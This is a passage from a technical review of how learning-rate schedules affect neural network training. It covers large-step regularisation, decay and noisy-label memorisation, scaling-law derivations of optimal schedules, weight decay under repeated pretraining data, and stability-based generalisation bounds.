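The band of step sizes also appeared in ordinary training with momentum, weight decay and image augmentation, although its lower edge was less clear. The best runs reached about 95% test accuracy, matching a standard schedule. Gradually lowering the step size from above the band through it largely repaired the damage, so starting above the band isn't necessarily a mistake.

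### Poor optimisation or lower capacity

Training loss may also be high at a large step size simply because the weights jump around too much to settle, even though the step size hasn't reduced what the network can learn. The two-weight model with a true slope of 3 does this at a step size of 0.5 and settles when the step size drops to 0.1.

The loss curve alone isn't enough to distinguish this from a real loss of capacity, but the rank of the features (the number of independent ones) can help. Andriushchenko and colleagues tracked this rank in a diagonal linear network with 80 examples and 200 inputs, only 20 of which affected the label. With mini-batch noise, the training loss levelled off at about 0.03 while the rank and the number of non-zero coefficients kept falling. Longer plateaus led to a lower final test loss. Full-batch training with large steps also reached a plateau, but its solution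 was much less sparse and its test loss didn't improve, so a plateau alone doesn't show that the solution is getting simpler.

Comparing networks at the same training loss helps rule out poor optimisation as the cause of a difference in test error. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a network with ten neurons in each hidden layer to imitate one with two, using 50 examples. All the schedules reached a training loss of 0.001, but those with longer large-step phases had sparser features and a lower test loss. Barsbey and colleagues' results meet a similar condition, since all their networks fitted their training sets.

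Reducing the step size later in training tests whether the network can still fit what it missed. If the loss falls quickly, the earlier steps were probably just too large for the weights to settle. If the weights have collapsed, recovery can be much slower. In the slope-0.1 example, 1,000 steps of size 0.5 shrink the weights so far that a typical run needs about 21,000 steps of size 0.05 to recover. The network can still learn the pattern in principle, but a run of normal length may end before it does.

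Recovery has to be interpreted with care, however. Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that even a run that did no better than random guessing could be a better starting point for small steps than fresh random weights. They suggest that the large steps had left some groups of weights very small, which made later steps more effective for those groups. Gradual decay worked for step sizes just above the good band, which suggests that much of the harm there came from lowering the step size abruptly and not from a permanent loss of capacity. The 12-point run that still couldn't fit its data after the step size dropped is stronger evidence of over-regularisation.

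## What learning-rate decay lets a model fit

Most schedules cut the step size before a run ends, and training and test accuracy often jump soon after the cut. The cut may raise the network's effective capacity, letting it fit patterns it couldn't fit before, or it may just let the weights settle. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to track what the network fits before and after the cut.

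### Learning two patterns in the wrong order

In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) set out to explain a puzzling pattern in the accuracy curves of image networks. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 with an initial step size of 0.1 or 0.01. The run that started at 0.01 had better training and validation accuracy until the first step-size cut, after 60 passes through the data. Then the run that started at 0.1 overtook it.

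To explain this, they constructed data in which each example contains one or both of two patterns, each of which reveals the label. The linear pattern consists of d noisy numbers, and a flat boundary separates the two classes. A simple classifier can fit this pattern but needs many examples to find the right boundary. The three-point pattern uses three nearly identical directions, z − ζ, z and z + ζ. The middle one has the label +1, and the outer two have the label −1. No linear classifier can fit this pattern, but a network can learn it from few examples.

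Suppose 20% of the examples contain only the linear pattern, 20% only the three-point pattern, and 60% both. With small steps, the network fits the three-point pattern first. Its output is then correct and confident on the examples with both patterns, so their gradient almost vanishes. With the logistic loss, an output of 5 in favour of the correct label leaves 0.7% of the largest possible gradient. The network therefore has to learn the linear pattern mostly from the 20% of examples that contain only that pattern. With large steps, it can't yet fit the three-point pattern, so it learns the linear one from the 80% of examples that contain it. After the learning rate drops, it learns the three-point pattern from the examples it still gets wrong.

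Fitting the three-point pattern requires ReLU neurons that switch on or off between neighbouring directions. These directions are only d^(−3/4) apart, or 0.001 for d = 10,000, so about one random neuron in 3,000 switches between the middle direction and a given neighbour. The analysis adds random noise to every gradient. Large steps block the pattern because they turn this noise into large weight movements, which keep changing which neurons switch there. Li and colleagues prove that, before the learning-rate cut, the network's output at the middle point stays close to the average of its outputs at the outer two, so it can't give the middle point a different label by more than a small margin.

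Their theorem covers a case where examples with only the linear pattern are rare. The training set has d/κ² examples for a small number κ, and a share p of about κ²/2 contains only the linear pattern. These roughly d/2 examples are too few to find a boundary in d dimensions. Training with small steps throughout gives a test error of at least order p, while starting with large steps reduces it to order pκ, up to a logarithmic factor. For κ = 0.1, ignoring constants, these are 0.5% and 0.05%. The gap is small, but it persists over a range of stopping points with very low training loss.

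In this model, large steps only delay learning the three-point pattern, and both runs end up fitting the training data. Large steps also create a lasting preference for a better solution, which the delay alone can't explain. The proof uses noise of equal strength in every direction, which real mini-batches don't produce. *On the Synergy Between Label Noise and Learning Rate Annealing* (2023) studies mini-batch training with added label noise and shows that, for certain data, good generalisation requires both mini-batches and decay from a large step size.

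Li and colleagues also tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by adding a 7×7-pixel patch that a network could easily memorise. About 20% of the images had no patch, 16% showed only the patch, and 64% had both. With a small step size, a WideResNet learned the patch very quickly. With a large initial step size, it learned the patch only after the step size was cut at pass 30. The small-step network reached 70% accuracy on images without the patch, compared with about 83% when it trained on the original dataset. Part of that drop may come from having fewer real pictures to learn from.

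A third network combined the small step size with random noise inside the network, which the researchers reduced at pass 30. It too learned the patch only after the reduction, so a large step size is not the only way to delay learning the patch. On ordinary CIFAR-10, such noise raised the small-step network's validation accuracy by 4.72 percentage points.

### Simple patterns, complex patterns and noise

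*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents a dataset built to score real patterns and noise separately. Half of the examples contain simple patterns and half contain complex ones. Each of the ten classes has 10 variants of the simple patterns and 100 of the complex patterns. The two kinds of pattern enter the network through different channels.

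A WideResNet trained with learning-rate decay learned the simple patterns quickly, and most of its later gains came from learning complex patterns after each cut in the rate. When You and colleagues held the step size constant, the network learned more of the complex patterns with smaller steps. The smallest constant step size worked about as well as the full schedule, so on clean data the large early steps did little except speed up training.

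With 10% noisy data added, however, the decaying schedule fitted less of the noise than the small constant step size did and was more accurate on complex patterns. Faster training doesn't explain why it fitted less noise. But the constant run spent all its passes at the small step size, while the decaying run spent only its last stage there. If networks memorise mainly at small step sizes, the decaying run may have had less time to memorise the noise. The result therefore supports the view that decay only delays memorisation at least as well as the view that it creates a lasting preference against it.

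You et al. measured how well features transferred to other tasks, because they couldn't label the patterns in real images as simple or complex. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, cutting the learning rate twice, and saved the network at the end of each stage. The second cut raised ImageNet accuracy from 69.33% to 75.91%. When they trained new classifiers on the frozen features, accuracy fell slightly on sketches, from 64.58% to 64.18%, but rose on Caltech256, a set of everyday objects, from 79.79% to 81.95%. They conclude that the network learns more specialised patterns after later cuts. Longer training could also explain these results, because there was no run that kept the learning rate constant for as long.

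Mini-batch noise seems to contribute to the benefit of learning-rate decay. When You and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 as a single batch, decay brought almost no benefit, no matter when they applied it. They argued that full-batch training either converges or diverges at a given step size, which leaves no oscillation for decay to remove. The edge-of-stability experiments of 2021 contradict that argument, because networks in those experiments oscillated for thousands of steps and still learned. The experimental result from You and colleagues still stands, but it covers only the step sizes they tried.

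### Settling without decay

You et al. also rejected the idea that decay mainly lets the weights settle. They reasoned that if it did, a run with large steps would occasionally reach a solution as good as the one found after the learning rate was cut, but their runs never did.

Without decay, training a network with many weights can circle a good solution indefinitely and never land close to it. Suppose the weights jitter independently in 1,000 equally curved directions. The extra loss from the jitter is a sum of 1,000 random contributions, so its standard deviation is only about 4.5% of its average. Even the lowest-loss step in ten thousand would have more than 80% of the average extra loss.

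Averaging the weights over many steps removes much of this jitter without reducing the step size. In *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024) kept a running average that favored recent weights and did not affect training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for 200 passes with cosine decay. The final weights reached a test accuracy of 77.63%, while the averaged weights reached 78.55% at around pass 145, when the step size was still about a sixth of its peak.

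So the network had already found a slightly better solution before the last part of the decay, and much of the usual jump in accuracy may come from the network settling into a solution it has already found.

### Noisy labels after the cut

Randomly wrong labels are a better test, because a network can fit them only by memorising individual examples. Tanaka, Ikami and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Optimization Framework for Learning with Noisy Labels*, trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with such labels. At a constant step size of 0.02, test accuracy rose early and then fell steadily as the network fitted the wrong labels, but at 0.2 it stayed high for all 120 passes through the training data.

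The larger step size covered ten times the intrinsic time and still memorised less, which rules out the simplest form of delay.

They also ran a schedule that started with a step size of 0.2 and divided it by ten after 40 and 80 passes. Test accuracy began to fall around the first cut. The table compares each run's best point with its end. The noise rate is the share of training images given a random label, which was occasionally the correct one. The last two columns give the share of training images for which the network's final prediction matched the true label, and the share expected if it had memorised every given label. All figures except the noise rate are averages or calculated values, in per cent.

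| Noise rate | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy | Final match with true labels | Match if fully memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.5 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 10% | 91.0 | 87.0 | 91.1 | 91 |
| 30% | 88.4 | 72.2 | 74.6 | 73 |
| 50% | 85.0 | 55.3 | 57.6 | 55 |
| 70% | 78.4 | 36.6 | 39.6 | 37 |
| 90% | 41.1 | 20.4 | 21.7 | 19 |

The values in the last two columns are nearly equal, so the networks had memorised almost every wrong label by the end. About 90% of the intrinsic time had passed before the first learning-rate cut, yet most of the damage came afterwards. The large early steps delayed memorisation but did not prevent it once the learning rate fell.

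Morales-Brotons and colleagues tested whether learning-rate decay causes memorisation or whether more training would produce it anyway. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with 40% of the labels wrong, to the point where the averaged weights did best, then either continued the cosine decay or held the step size constant. The network memorised the wrong labels under continued decay but not at a constant step size, and they attribute the overfitting to the decay rather than the additional training. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a schedule can prevent training from finding a function, but a failure to memorise the labels does not prove that training at that step size could never do so.

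Another of their experiments suggests that large steps limit how many wrong labels the network memorises, rather than hiding the memorisation behind jitter. They trained ResNet-34 on a version of CIFAR-100 in which human annotators had mislabelled about 40% of the images. At pass 99, the averaged weights fitted 90% of the correctly labelled training images but only 28.8% of the mislabelled ones. The ordinary weights didn't fit 90% of the correctly labelled images until pass 142, when the step size was much smaller, and by then they also fitted 68.2% of the mislabelled ones. If the large steps had only hidden the memorised wrong labels, averaging the weights should have revealed them along with the correct ones.

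The averaged weights reached a peak test accuracy of 65.15% at a step size of about 0.4 and fell to 55.5% by the end of the run, so averaging didn't prevent the drop in accuracy either once the step size became small.

Tanaka and colleagues used the large-step phase to repair the labels. They trained a network at a fairly high step size while gradually replacing the given labels with the network's own predictions, then trained a new network on the resulting labels. At a noise rate of 50%, this raised the final test accuracy from 55.3% to 89.8%. The best step size for the repair stage rose from 0.01 without noise to 0.12 at a noise rate of 90%. At a noise rate of 70%, validation accuracy rose from 79.5% with a step size of 0.005 to 85.5% with 0.08, but fell to 83.8% with 0.2.

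How well large steps protect against wrong labels also depends on the kind of error. In another test, the labels came from clustering the features of a network already trained on ImageNet, and 37.5% of them were wrong. The new network fitted these labels more easily than labels with 30% random noise, and the repair method corrected them poorly. Large steps can keep a network from fitting errors it has to memorise one by one, but they are less effective against consistent mistakes, which the network can learn as it would a real pattern.

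### The same benefit in a convex problem

Li and colleagues considered non-convexity crucial to their result because a strongly convex loss has only one minimum, so the path to it shouldn't affect the final model. Nakkiran (2020), in *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, pointed out that the path does affect the model if training stops before reaching the minimum.

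His example fits two weights. Each data point reveals the true value of one of them, with equal probability and no noise. With three data points, there is a 3/4 chance that one weight appears twice and the other once. If e₁ and e₂ are the errors in these weights, the losses are

training loss = ⅔e₁² + ⅓e₂²

test loss = ½e₁² + ½e₂²

Suppose training stops at a small training loss ε. The test loss is 0.75ε if all the remaining error is in the weight that appeared twice, and 1.5ε if it is all in the other weight.

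Gradient flow reduces e₁ twice as fast as e₂, so it ends close to the worse case. A gradient step of size 1.5 flips the sign of e₁, the error in the weight that appeared twice, and sets e₂ to 0. If training then switches to tiny steps, it reduces e₁ until the loss reaches ε, and ends in the better case. With both errors starting at 1 and ε = 0.001, the test loss is about 0.0015 with tiny steps throughout and 0.00075 with the large step first.

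The benefit comes from favoring one solution over another with the same training loss, and it disappears if both runs continue to the minimum. It doesn't require mini-batch noise or a change in which functions the model can reach. Beugnot and colleagues later found the same kind of effect in kernel methods.

Decay helps here because chance made one weight look more important in the training data than it really is. With different test data, decay can do harm. If the test loss were 0.9e₁² + 0.1e₂², starting with the large step would give a loss of 1.35ε, while tiny steps alone would give about 0.3ε. Nakkiran calls this a toy example. He notes that real networks have many separate regions of good solutions, and that the initial step size may affect which region training enters. His mechanism could operate alongside the one Li and colleagues describe.

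### Faster training towards a single solution

Large steps can also be useful when the step size doesn't affect the final solution. *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Marion and Bartlett, 2025) studies a linear classifier with the logistic loss and a ridge penalty of strength λ on linearly separable data. The penalty makes the minimum unique, so every step size that converges leads to the same function.

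Gradient descent needs roughly 1/λ steps when the step size is small enough for the loss to fall at every step. Wu and colleagues prove that a constant step size of order 1/√λ reduces this to roughly 1/√λ when λ is small enough for the size of the dataset. For λ = 10⁻⁶ and at most about a thousand examples, that is a thousand steps instead of a million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

At first, the large steps can make the loss rise and fall. The logistic loss flattens out once the classifier gets examples right by a wide margin, so training with the same step size later becomes stable and progresses rapidly. Wu and colleagues construct a two-point dataset on which no step size that keeps the loss falling throughout can achieve this speed.

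This is only a delay and doesn't affect capacity, even though the large-step run might well predict better after a thousand steps. The theorem concerns a constant step size, but decay also has benefits unrelated to capacity. Attia and Koren's *Benefits of Learning Rate Annealing for Tuning-Robustness in Stochastic Optimization* shows that in convex problems, decaying the step size to zero makes training less sensitive to a badly chosen initial step size.

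### When networks fit noise first

The explanation by You and colleagues assumes that networks learn real patterns before they memorise noise, so cutting the learning rate at the right time can separate the two. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found a case where the order is reversed. They trained two-layer networks to add numbers modulo 113, where 50 + 70 gives 7, with some training answers replaced by random ones. In full-batch training, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the correct ones with several optimisers, including Adam and plain gradient descent.

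Liu and Lu think that the correct and wrong answers initially pull the weights in partly opposite directions, and that each update can make more progress per example on the smaller group. A full batch repeats the same pull at every step. They expect the effect to weaken or disappear with small batches, which contain different wrong answers each time. This fits the full-batch results of Kwag and colleagues, where large steps sped up the fitting of mislabelled images. Large steps may therefore depend on mini-batches to suppress noise in the image experiments.

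Liu and Lu report the same reversal on MNIST, but the evidence is weak. With 5% of the labels wrong, the network matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones after the first full-batch pass. A network that predicts the true digit 2.86% of the time, and otherwise predicts the other nine digits equally often, would match a random wrong label 10.8% of the time without memorising anything. By the second pass, the network matched 46.29% of the correct labels and 6.47% of the wrong ones.

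The arithmetic result is more reliable because chance agreement is below 1% and large enough networks eventually fit every wrong answer. It shows that networks don't always fit noise last, but it doesn't test learning-rate decay, because the step size stayed constant after a ten-step warm-up.

These networks learned the rule even though they fit the noise. Each neuron's weights contained a repeating wave that encoded modular addition, mixed with other components that stored the wrong answers. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, test accuracy became nearly perfect, even for networks trained with 80% wrong answers. A network whose test accuracy falls after a cut in the step size may likewise still contain the real pattern.

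## The shape of the schedule when each example is seen once

The networks in the noisy-label experiments could memorise wrong labels because they trained on each one dozens of times. Large language models usually train on each piece of text only once. Every batch is then new, so the training loss measured just before each update equals the test loss on average. A misleading example still moves the weights in the wrong direction, but it does so only once, and later steps gradually undo its effect.

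The schedule therefore no longer has to keep the model from memorising a fixed training set. It still affects how many weak patterns the model has time to learn and how much gradient noise remains in the weights at the end of training.

### Signal and noise in one formula

*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* derives a formula that contains both effects. It studies one-pass stochastic gradient descent on least squares with fixed features. The j-th largest eigenvalue is j^(−q), and the j-th pattern's share of the target falls as j^(−(1+sq)). Up to constant factors, the expected excess loss after k steps is

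excess loss ≈ S(tₖ) + Σ_{j<k} K(tₖ − tⱼ) ηⱼ²

Here tₖ is the intrinsic time, the sum of the step sizes so far.

S(t) = (1 + t)^(−s) is the signal that training has not yet learned by intrinsic time t. The error in each pattern shrinks exponentially, as in early stopping, but the sum of these errors over ever weaker patterns shrinks only as a power of t. By time t, training has learned roughly t^(1/q) patterns, those with eigenvalues above about 1/t. When s is smaller, more of the target lies in weak patterns, so the task is harder.

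The factor ηⱼ² is the variance of the noise that step j adds, up to a constant.

The forgetting kernel K(t) = (1 + t)^(−(2−1/q)) is the fraction of that noise that still raises the loss after a further intrinsic time t. Later steps pull the weights back towards the best fit, quickly along strong directions and slowly along weak ones. With q = 2, about a thousandth of the noise remains after 100 units of intrinsic time. Lowering the step size therefore reduces new noise but also slows learning and the forgetting of older noise.

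The full formula has an extra error term for models with a limited number of features. It also divides the noise by the batch size.

The paper's capacity exponent, q, describes how fast the eigenvalues of the features fall. A smaller q means higher capacity because more of the features remain usable. The exponent doesn't measure effective capacity, meaning which functions a schedule can reach.

### A constant schedule and one with a final decay

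This example assumes that q = 2, a run lasts a million steps, the step size can't exceed 0.1, and every constant in the formula is 1. It compares a hard task with s = 0.2 and an easy one with s = 1. Patterns beyond the hundredth make up about 13% of the hard target but only 0.004% of the easy one. The table uses a peak step size close to the best one for each schedule and task. The figures are rounded.

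| Task | Schedule | Peak | Signal not learned | Noise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Constant | 0.015 | 0.146 | 0.030 | 0.176 |
| Hard | Constant, linear decay over last 20% | 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.112 |
| Hard | Linear decay from the start | 0.1 | 0.115 | 0.005 | 0.119 |
| Easy | Constant | 0.0008 | 0.00125 | 0.00154 | 0.00279 |
| Easy | Constant, linear decay over last 20% | 0.002 | 0.00056 | 0.00085 | 0.00141 |
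| Easy | Linear decay from the start | 0.005 | 0.00040 | 0.00072 | 0.00112 |

Both decaying schedules allow a higher peak step size than a constant schedule does. Keeping the step size at its maximum for most of the run works better on the hard task, but decaying from the start works better on the easy task.

In the hard run with a final decay, the loss falls from about 0.30 when the decay begins to 0.11 by the end. Almost all of that drop comes from a reduction in noise, since the unlearned signal only falls from 0.105 to 0.102. In this model, the sudden improvement when the learning rate drops comes from the weights settling, and the model learns hardly anything new.

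### When to decay, and how steeply

*Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* works backwards from the formula to the schedule with the lowest final loss. If the total intrinsic time T is fixed, the unlearned signal is fixed too, and only the noise depends on the shape. The noise is lowest when the step size at each moment is inversely proportional to the square root of K, the fraction of its noise that will survive to the end. Steps near the end should therefore be the smallest. Over a run of N steps, the resulting step size at step z is approximately proportional to

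(1 − z/N)^(2q−1)

The exponent depends on the features, not the target. For q = 2 it is 3, so the step size halfway through the decay is 1/8 of the peak. For q = 5 it is 9, so the step size at the same point is 1/512 of the peak.

With this shape, the final loss is of order

T^(−s) + T^(1/q)/N

Since T^(1/q) is roughly the number of patterns learned, the noise term is the number of patterns per training example. An ordinary least-squares fit with that many weights has a noise error of the same order. So the sum of the step sizes still controls capacity with fresh data, because every extra pattern the model learns also adds some noise error.

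Balancing the two terms gives the best T. For easy tasks, where s is above 1 − 1/q, the best peak step size shrinks as runs get longer, and the schedule should decay from the beginning. For hard tasks, where s is below 1 − 1/q, balancing them would require steps above the stability limit, so the best schedule stays at the limit for most of the run and decays at the end with the same exponent, 2q − 1. The decaying share of the run shrinks as N grows. For the hard task in the table, it is of order N^(−0.2), or about 6% of a million-step run if we ignore constants.

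This gives a theoretical reason for warmup-stable-decay schedules. Exponential decay from the start is a poor substitute on hard tasks. If it lowers the step size from a peak a to a/N over N steps, its intrinsic time is smaller than a constant schedule's by a factor of log N, which is about 14 for a million steps.

The shape must also stretch with the length of the run. Suppose the schedule is a fixed function of the step number k, such as 1/√k, and only its overall scale is tuned for each run. The paper proves that no non-increasing schedule of this kind can beat the rate N^(−s/(s+1)), which a well-tuned constant step size already achieves. On the easy task in the table, that rate is N^(−1/2), compared with N^(−2/3) for the optimal schedule.

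### Why cosine decay saturates

Engineers usually pick a schedule shape and tune only the peak step size. Suppose the step size falls in proportion to (1 − x)^p near the end of the run, where x is the fraction of the run completed. Linear decay has p = 1, and cosine decay has p = 2 because 1 + cos(πx) is close to a multiple of (1 − x)² when x is near 1.

A shape with p above q − 1 reaches the best possible rate once the peak is tuned, even if p isn't 2q − 1. On hard tasks, it can do this without a long constant phase. Using the exact optimal shape therefore matters less than the theorem might suggest, as the small gap between the two decaying schedules in the table also shows.

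When p is below q − 1, noise from the last few steps can dominate. Noise barely decays over about one unit of intrinsic time, so the final loss can't be much lower than the step size when one unit remains. For a shape with exponent p, that step size is of order T^(1/(p+1))/N. If this exceeds T^(1/q)/N, the older noise contributes little, and the error rate on sufficiently easy tasks stops improving as q rises. The paper calls this "schedule-induced capacity saturation". It can happen with cosine decay when q is above 3.

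The paper's example has s = 0.8 and q = 5. A schedule with p = 4.2 should reach an error of order N^(−0.8), while cosine decay should reach only N^(−0.71). Making the run a hundred times longer would divide the error by about 40 with the steeper decay and by about 26 with cosine. Averages over 500 simulated runs, with the peak tuned separately for each run length, followed both predictions.

A larger q means lower capacity, so the name can mislead. Cosine decay fails to exploit the faster forgetting that is possible when the eigenvalues fall steeply, but it doesn't stop a high-capacity model from using its features.

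### From kernel regression to language models

The schedule shapes are proved optimal for the formula, which matches training only up to constant factors. For one-pass stochastic gradient descent in kernel regression, the same paper proves that power decay with a suitable exponent achieves the best rate any method can guarantee on easy tasks. On hard tasks, power decay achieves the best rate available to one-pass stochastic gradient descent with bounded steps. These proofs don't cover networks whose features change during training.

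The researchers tested the prediction about task difficulty on small networks, using a constant step size followed by linear decay. In one experiment, they trained two-layer networks to fit functions on a circle. Validation loss was lowest when decay took up half the run for a target with much fine detail, and the whole run for a very smooth target. Each result was an average over 32 runs. With half the peak step size, the best decay lengths were 40% and 90% of the run, although 90% and 100% were almost equally good for the smooth target.

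They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. With the original 100 classes, accuracy was highest when decay took up 40% of the run after warm-up. When the task was only to separate animals from everything else, decaying throughout worked best. This is weaker evidence for the theory because they averaged only three runs per setting and each run made five passes through the data.

*Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* fits the formula to the loss curves of language models. The researchers trained models with 400 million and 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They fitted seven constants to the loss curve from a step-decay schedule, then accurately predicted the curves for cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules without refitting.

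They then used a fitted formula to search for the best schedule for another 1-billion-parameter model, over 33,907 steps. The search produced a long constant phase followed by a decay to far below a tenth of the peak step size. In a real training run, this schedule gave a lower final loss than the cosine, step-decay and warmup-stable-decay schedules they tested. Some of the gain may come from the very low final step size, since the step-decay schedule stopped at a tenth of the peak.

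A good fit doesn't show that language models learn by the same mechanism as kernel regression, because the exponents were fitted rather than derived from the features. The 2026 paper also leaves open what corresponds to task difficulty in language-model training. It suggests that batch size may matter, since larger batches reduce the noise but allow fewer steps on a fixed amount of data.

### When the data have to be repeated

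Once a model has trained on all the available text, further training must repeat it, and memorisation becomes a problem again. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained language models on 10 to 100 million tokens with a constant learning rate and no weight decay. The validation loss reached its minimum after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while the training loss kept falling. Larger models reached their minimum in fewer passes.

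The shape of the schedule affects how soon validation loss starts to rise when data is repeated. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares a constant learning rate with schedules whose decay started at 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the run. The earlier the decay began, the fewer repetitions it took for the loss to rise, and the constant rate allowed the most. This resembles the noisy-label experiments, in which image networks memorised mainly at small step sizes. But too much repetition did harm under every schedule, and a later rise doesn't mean a lower loss, since a constant rate also leaves more noise in the weights.

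Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, provide the clearest test of whether tuning the learning rate is enough to prevent overfitting. They trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text, tuning the peak learning rate and the number of passes for each model size. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the models still overfitted, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss this recipe could reach was 3.75.

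When Kim and colleagues also tuned the weight decay, the best values were 0.8 to 3.2, up to 32 times the usual setting. A model with only 300 million parameters then reached a loss of 3.57, and the loss kept falling as model size increased. The researchers extrapolate to a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model.

The stronger penalty also changed the best schedule. For the 300-million-parameter model, the best run with the usual weight decay made 8 passes with a peak rate of 0.001. The best run with tuned weight decay made 16 passes with a peak of 0.003, so its step sizes added up to about six times the total. With the stronger penalty, the model could train further before overfitting.

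The usual weight decay setting is a very weak penalty in such a short run, because the total effect of weight decay depends on the sum of the step sizes. With batches of about 262,000 tokens and no gradient updates to counteract the decay, the usual settings would shrink the weights by only about 26% over the entire run, while the tuned settings would shrink them by a factor of more than a trillion.

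*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary next-token models with 1 billion parameters trained on 96 billion tokens, either in one pass through fresh text or in 96 passes through 1 billion tokens. Weight decay didn't help in the single pass, where removing it sped up training, but removing it severely worsened the validation loss when text was repeated. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) finds that a weight decay of 0.1 doesn't prevent overfitting on repeated data, and that results improve steadily up to 0.5, the highest value tried.

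In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate and weight decay together for 110 combinations of dataset size, model size and number of passes. The loss was most sensitive to the learning rate when there were few passes, and to weight decay when there were many. According to their fitted rules, doubling the number of passes raises the best weight decay by about 58% and lowers the best learning rate by about 31%. The sum of the step sizes then grows by about 38% instead of doubling, so some of the adjustment comes from the schedule.

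The rules of Baron and colleagues also help explain an apparent conflict over model size. Kim and colleagues found that larger models need more weight decay, while *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that small models need the most, with a value of 1.6 for a 30-million-parameter model. Kim and colleagues' finding applies to a fixed amount of data, whereas the other paper fixes the number of tokens per parameter, so its smaller models train on less text. Under Baron and colleagues' rules, less data raises the best weight decay more than a smaller model lowers it.

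*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) finds that the number of passes before the benefit of repeating data levels off grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. In language-model runs on 0.2 to 2 billion tokens, this held both at a constant learning rate and after a final pass of linear decay.

In these experiments, tuning the peak learning rate and the length of the run wasn't enough, and the models also needed much stronger weight decay. The experiments don't show whether a better schedule shape could replace some of that weight decay, because Kim and colleagues used cosine decay to zero in every run, and the comparison of decay starting points held the other training settings fixed.

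## Generalisation guarantees from limited movement

When training repeats its data, the model can depend too heavily on individual examples. If replacing any one example would barely change the model, it can't have memorised much. This insensitivity to single examples is called algorithmic stability, and it gives a bound on the generalisation gap that depends directly on the step sizes.

### Replacing one example

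Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) applied the idea to stochastic gradient descent in *Train faster, generalize better*. A training procedure is ε-uniformly stable if, for any two training sets of n examples that differ in a single example, the expected losses of the two resulting models differ by at most ε on every possible test example. The expectation is over the procedure's random choices.

The expected generalisation gap is then at most ε. Suppose we replace a training example A with a new example B from the same source and retrain. The new model has never seen A, so on average its loss on A equals the test loss. By stability, the original model's loss on A, which is part of its training loss, is within ε of the new model's loss on A. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) points out that this bounds only the average gap over training sets, so the gap can still be large for a particular one.

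Fitting a flat line with a batch size of 1 shows how stability arises. Suppose two runs draw the same points in the same order, but one of the n labels differs by Δ between them. Every step multiplies the distance between the two lines by 1 − η, and a step on the changed point also adds ηΔ. The runs draw that point about once every n steps, so the average distance never exceeds Δ/n, however long the runs last.

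### The coupling argument

With most convex losses, steps on shared examples don't move the two runs further apart, though they bring the runs together less reliably. Hardt and colleagues assume that the gradient on any one example has length at most L and that the curvature of its loss is at most β. They start both runs at the same weights, use the same random draws, and track the distance between their weights.

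With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both training sets share. On a parabola with curvature s, this step multiplies the distance between the two runs by |1 − ηs|, which is at most 1 if η is at most 2/β. The distance therefore can't grow, and the same is true for any convex loss that meets the assumptions. With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. Each run then moves by at most ηL, so the distance grows by at most 2ηL.

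The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2ηL/n per step. Since the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, adding up the steps gives

expected gap ≤ (2L²/n)(η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T)

Neither the number of weights nor the order of the steps appears in the bound. The same kind of argument gives the sample error τ/n in Lin and colleagues' three-term bound.

The table gives the bound for L = 1. The usual step size for a single pass is of order 1/√n.

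| Examples | Passes | Step size | Sum of step sizes | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 100 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.002 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.001 | 10,000 | 0.02 |

A small generalisation gap is no use if the training loss is still high, so Hardt and colleagues add a classical bound on how far the training loss is from its minimum and choose the constant step size that minimises the total. For 10,000 examples, L = 1 and a start at distance 1 from the best fit, the best step size is 0.0058 for one pass and 0.00069 for ten. The step sizes add up to 58 and 69 respectively, and the best sum never exceeds 71, however many passes the run makes. The combined bound falls slightly, from 0.017 for one pass to 0.0145 for ten, so extra passes do no harm if the step size is adjusted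 this way.

If the curvature is also at least γ > 0 everywhere, as with a ridge penalty, and the weights are confined to a bounded region, the bound becomes 2L²/(γn) for constant step sizes up to 1/β. It no longer depends on the length of the run.

The convex bound can be improved only by a constant factor, unless one assumes more about the loss or the data. In *Stability of SGD*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) constructed smooth convex losses on which the instability grows in proportion to the sum of the step sizes divided by n.

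### Without convexity

A neural network's loss can curve downwards, and steps on shared examples can then drive the two runs apart. With curvature −β, each step multiplies their distance by 1 + ηβ. Over a whole run this compounds to about

e^(β(η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T))

With β = 1 and one pass over 10,000 examples at a step size of 0.01, the factor is about 10⁴³. For the factor to grow only as a power of the number of steps T, the sum of the step sizes has to grow like log T, which means that step t has a size of about c/t for some constant c.

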